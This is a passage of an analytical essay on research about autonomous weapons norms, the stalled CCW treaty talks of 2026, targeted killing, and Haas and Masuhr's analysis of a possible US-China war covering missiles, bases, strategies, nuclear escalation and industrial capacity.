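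If Bode and Huelss are right, a treaty that restricts only the use of autonomous weapons could come too late. But their theory is hard to test, because routines can also favour restraint. They acknowledge that armed forces, which depend on control, have often been reluctant to leave attack decisions to software. The US Air Force's requirement that a human decide when its new uncrewed jets fire is a procedural norm that favours restraint.

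In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) later applied the theory to targeted killing. The UN Charter bans the use of force but makes an exception for self-defence, which governments have interpreted broadly. Some claim a right to attack people in another country if its government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat they pose. Bode argues that such practices, when repeated, can make the use of force seem normal without becoming law. She gives technology a large role, suggesting that drones may have made the practices possible. Most of the killings of 2025 and 2026 did not depend on a new kind of weapon, so they fit her point about repetition better than her point about technology.

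### Regulation and central control

Haas and Fischer's doubts about regulation have proved justified so far. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already bans blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts first met in November 2017, a few months after the article appeared. According to Bode and Huelss, 22 countries wanted a ban by then, but none was a major developer of the technology. China had supported a binding agreement in 2016 without defining which weapons it should cover.

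The group later worked under a mandate that CCW members agreed in 2023, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Ambassador In den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group had also worked on a "set of elements" that could form the basis of future rules. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate calls these elements "a solid basis" for further work under whatever mandate the CCW's review conference chose.

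That conference met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold more talks and develop new rules within two years. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would continue talking until 2028. In den Bosch had warned in March, according to Al-Monitor (2026), that without an agreement some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere. The states that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably not join such a treaty.

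A treaty banning autonomous weapons might not cover the weapons that worried Haas and Fischer if it used the American definition. The Pentagon's 2012 policy classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous", rather than autonomous, if a human operator has selected the individual target or group of targets. A targeted killing meets that condition by definition. The ban might therefore not apply to an aircraft that searched for a named general, identified him and attacked without further instructions. Some critics quoted by Bode and Huelss reject the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons altogether.

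Central control could stop a local commander or a machine from killing a foreign leader when the government does not want to risk a wider war, but it has limits of its own. Jamming can break it, a danger described in the 2014 essay, and governments can loosen it. In 2017, Haas and Fischer saw early signs that the Trump administration was moving towards a less centralised procedure for targeted killings. Central control also offers no protection when national leaders want the killing, as they did when the United States and Israel attacked Tehran in February 2026.

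## Air power, missiles and a possible war between the United States and China

In the 2014 essay, Haas treated autonomous aircraft as a possible way through strong air defences. Six years later he wrote about a possible war between the United States and China, in which such defences might matter most. Haas and Masuhr (2020), in *US-China Relations and the Specter of Great Power War*, argue that this war is unlikely but no longer remote, and that the greatest danger will last into the 2030s and probably beyond. In the abstract of the yearbook containing the chapter, Haas and colleagues write that both sides are "very actively planning" for a major war in the next decade or two.

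Niklas Masuhr worked at CSS on current wars, military doctrine and technology. In 2019 he wrote policy briefs on military uses of artificial intelligence and on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. He has since become a research fellow at the Defence AI Observatory and a doctoral candidate in Hamburg, according to Helmut-Schmidt-University's staff page *Niklas Masuhr, M.A*, last updated in April 2025. Oliver Thränert, who edited the yearbook with Haas, specializes in arms control. Earlier, Martin Zapfe and Haas wrote *Rüstungsbeschaffung (1)* (2015), a German-language policy brief on the political and military framework of arms procurement.

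### Why war is no longer remote

Haas and Masuhr begin with the history of rivalries, citing two earlier studies. These found that long-standing rivals took part in 78 per cent of 95 wars between states since the 1820s, and that long rivalries preceded 87 per cent of 47 such wars in the twentieth century. These are shares of wars that involve rivals, whereas predicting whether a particular rivalry will lead to war requires the share of rivalries that do. Haas and Masuhr cite a lower figure for that, about half, though they say that coin-toss odds should be "deeply disconcerting".

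This figure sounds so alarming partly because it has no time limit. If a rivalry has an even chance of producing a war within fifty years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of war is about 13 per cent in the first ten years and 24 per cent in the first twenty. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an even chance of war over the life of a rivalry is compatible with the authors' view that war is currently unlikely.

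Haas and Masuhr also cite a Harvard project on 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one. Twelve ended in war, and all of those wars began before 1945. The two later cases, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, did not end in war. Two cases are too few to show that nuclear weapons prevented war, but the older cases may not be a reliable guide to a rivalry between nuclear powers. Haas and Masuhr accept that war may be less likely than the statistics imply.

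Their argument therefore depends more on the particular conflict. The United States and China have incompatible aims for East Asia, and China is catching up in the region, although the United States remains much stronger globally. Taiwan is the most direct path to war, because Beijing is committed to using force to prevent Taiwan's formal separation and Washington's reputation would suffer if it failed to respond. War could also follow from the collapse of North Korea or from clashes in the South or East China Sea, where it is less clear what would provoke China to fight.

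### China's plans

Haas and Masuhr were most struck by how far China had raised its ambitions. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had previously aimed to contest American superiority and inflict heavy losses if the United States intervened. By 2020, they write, it was designing its forces and plans to defeat the United States and its allies outright in a regional war. President Xi Jinping wanted the PLA to largely complete its modernisation by 2035 and become a "world-class" force by 2050. Haas and Masuhr thought both goals were achievable.

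Leaders tend to enter wars they think they can win. According to Haas and Masuhr, the most dangerous combination would be an American government that thinks it can still win, but not for much longer, and a Chinese government that wrongly thinks it can win already. Washington would have a reason to fight soon, and Beijing would have little reason to back down. Haas describes a similar pressure in his account of autonomous weapons in a crisis, but there it builds over hours instead of over years of rearmament.

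The PLA seeks to win through "systems destruction warfare". Modern armed forces depend on the links between their sensors, commanders and weapons. The PLA would attack these links, including those in space and cyberspace, until enemy units could no longer act together. Its planners took inspiration from Western operations in the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War. Haas and Masuhr compare the concept to effects-based operations, and Mattis's objection that war is unpredictable applies to systems destruction warfare too.

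China's "Three Warfares" concept consists of steering public opinion, exploiting an opponent's psychological weaknesses and using the law to create favourable conditions for further action. Haas and Masuhr found it unclear how far China would combine these activities with combat.

Neither side can check its plans against much relevant experience. China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and the United States faced a far weaker opponent in the Gulf in 1991. The most recent air and sea campaign between roughly equal forces was the Falklands War of 1982. Haas and Masuhr warn that current expectations of a war between the United States and China could prove "totally inaccurate".

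### American bases and forces

The United States prefers to assemble its forces somewhere safe and then overwhelm a regional enemy at a time of its choosing. Haas and Masuhr argue that Chinese missiles have undermined this approach. Ballistic and cruise missiles can hit American bases in Japan and elsewhere in the western Pacific, and the DF-21D anti-ship missile threatens ships bringing reinforcements.

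They also blame the United States for part of the problem. Most of its major conventional weapons originated in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Navy and Air Force had neglected training for large conventional wars during two long counterinsurgency campaigns. Each weakness has an obvious remedy, such as hardening the bases or changing the training. It is harder to adopt all the remedies together with an existing force that still has commitments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

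Later research supports their concern about bases. Thomas Shugart, whose earlier work on Chinese missiles they cite, wrote *Concrete Sky* (2025) with Timothy Walton. Shugart and Walton found that China had more than doubled its aircraft shelters since the early 2010s, to over 3,000. In the same period, the United States had added only two hardened shelters within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, not counting South Korea.

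The Mitchell Institute was still calling on the United States to develop and deploy layered missile defences for its air bases in *Winning at Sea* (July 2026). The institute promotes American air power and is not neutral about spending on it, but its diagnosis is close to Haas and Masuhr's. Gorremans (2025) writes for the French think tank Ifri that Chinese and Russian air defences challenge the West's ability to win control of the air. He thinks the best way to win it is to attack the enemy's air power, which is difficult if the attacking aircraft cannot safely use their own runways.

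### Three ways to fight

Haas and Masuhr describe three options under discussion in Washington, which differ mainly in how close American forces would go to the Chinese mainland.

In an *air-sea offensive*, the United States would attack the Chinese fleet in or near its ports and strike command posts, communications and selected weapons on the mainland. Supporters think American forces would outfight Chinese forces left without central command, and that the plan would reassure Japan and Taiwan. But the PLA has merged the command systems of its conventional and nuclear long-range missiles, so attacks on one would weaken the other. This could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which Beijing uses nuclear weapons because it fears losing them. The plan also depends on overwhelming force and would be of little use against limited or covert aggression.

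Under *maritime containment*, American marines and soldiers would seize small islands along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. They would base anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles there to keep the Chinese navy between the chain and the mainland. This strategy avoids strikes on the mainland and keeps most American forces beyond the ranges at which China is most effective. Haas and Masuhr raise few objections to it, although it has clear weaknesses. Losing Taiwan would open a gap in the chain, and the island garrisons would need supplies while under threat from Chinese missiles.

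*Offshore control* is a distant blockade. Haas and Masuhr cite an estimate that 70 per cent of China's oil imports pass Singapore and go through the Malacca Strait, which about 60,000 ships use each year. The two nearby alternatives, the Lombok and Sunda Straits, carried only 3,900 and 3,500 ships a year, according to a 2016 study. The American navy is strong enough to threaten this trade far from China, but the PLA might achieve its aims before China ran short of fuel. Haas and Masuhr also think it "particularly far-fetched" that the United States could cut off China without damaging other economies or angering their governments.

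They do not choose between the options, though their criticism falls mostly on the offensive and the blockade.

### Nuclear escalation

Haas and Masuhr cite a 2019 estimate that China had about 290 nuclear warheads, fewer than half of them for intercontinental missiles. Chinese planners thought a small arsenal was enough, because an opponent would not risk even a few warheads surviving its attack. American planners thought deterrence was harder to maintain and required a large and varied force.

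If the Chinese planners are right, the American advantage in numbers hardly matters. But this would not necessarily prevent a conventional war. Two states that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may take greater risks below that level, which strategists call the *stability-instability paradox*. Haas and Masuhr found that planners on both sides tended to think about conventional war separately from nuclear weapons. Chinese planners appeared to believe that they could control escalation, and American planners seemed to agree implicitly, but either side could be wrong about where the nuclear threshold lies.

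Haas and Masuhr suggest that if the Chinese planners are wrong and their deterrent is fragile, the United States might be able to cross some Chinese red lines, perhaps even attack the mainland, without provoking a nuclear response. This does not fit easily with their criticism of the air-sea offensive, where they argue that fear of losing a vulnerable arsenal might drive Beijing to use it. A fragile deterrent could make China more cautious before an attack and more desperate during one, but Haas and Masuhr do not work out which effect would be stronger.

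Haas and Masuhr thought China's nuclear arsenal might double. The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, published in December 2025, put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, already more than twice the 2019 estimate, and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Haas and Masuhr were right that the United States would keep a considerable lead, since it has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. But a larger Chinese arsenal is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so it is less plausible that the United States could strike the mainland without nuclear risk. The danger that both sides feel safe enough to fight a conventional war has therefore become more important.

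### Replacing losses

Both sides would lose ships, aircraft and missiles quickly, because both now have accurate long-range weapons. Haas and Masuhr think China would find it easier to replace its losses. It has a large industrial base, partly because it has absorbed American manufacturing, while the United States relies on a few specialised arms companies and has lost shipyards and skilled workers. American civilian factories could switch to making weapons in the Second World War, but today's weapons are too complex for the country to repeat this on the same scale.

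Geography adds to the problem. The United States would have to assemble replacements and move them across the Pacific, giving the PLA time to rebuild its forces and put pressure on American allies. China could also fire many of its missiles from its own territory, where it can hide launchers and store ammunition more easily than on a ship. Haas and Masuhr fear that an American government short of conventional forces would rely too heavily on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, though they do not predict that China would out-produce the United States in a given war.

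### Drones and autonomous weapons

Haas and Masuhr's argument does not involve autonomous weapons or drones of any kind. This is surprising, since Haas had named autonomous systems among his interests only months earlier and Masuhr had just written about military AI. The subject would have fitted easily, because an air-sea offensive would send aircraft into the kind of airspace that Haas thought in 2014 would push air forces towards autonomy. Drones could also have appeared among the cheap weapons that the United States might build quickly to replace its losses, but Haas and Masuhr's examples are missile boats and wheeled vehicles with extra armour and guns.

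The yearbook covers events up to 1 March 2020. The wars in Nagorno-Karabakh later that year and in Ukraine from 2022 made the value of cheap drones much clearer. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Gorremans includes drones among the "potential game changers" that might get around or undermine the traditional Western approach to controlling the air.

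Haas and Masuhr's conclusion about industry might still hold in a war fought with drones. Chinese companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones, so a war that used up thousands of cheap aircraft could increase China's advantage in production.

### Europe

Haas and Masuhr thought complacency about a great-power war was especially widespread in Europe. Even if the fighting stayed in East Asia, it would damage economies around the world. Europe could also suffer without a war if the United States concentrated its forces against China and lost some of its military superiority elsewhere. Haas and Masuhr did not say how Europe should respond. The yearbook's next chapter, by Henrik Larsen and Linda Maduz, deals with Europe directly but covers Chinese influence and investment.

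American policy has since moved in the direction they expected. In February 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told allies in Brussels that the United States could no longer focus primarily on European security and was giving priority to deterring China. European air forces have taken on some additional tasks. According to the Atlantic Council, Sweden sent six Gripen fighters to guard Iceland's airspace, the first time it had led a NATO air policing mission since joining the alliance two years earlier. But it is hard to judge from a peacetime patrol by six fighters whether Europe could fight a major air war without American help.

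The United States has also struggled to stay focused on China. Haas and Masuhr noted in 2020 that American strategists increasingly saw wars in the Middle East as voluntary distractions from China. In February 2026 the United States nevertheless joined Israel in attacking Iran.
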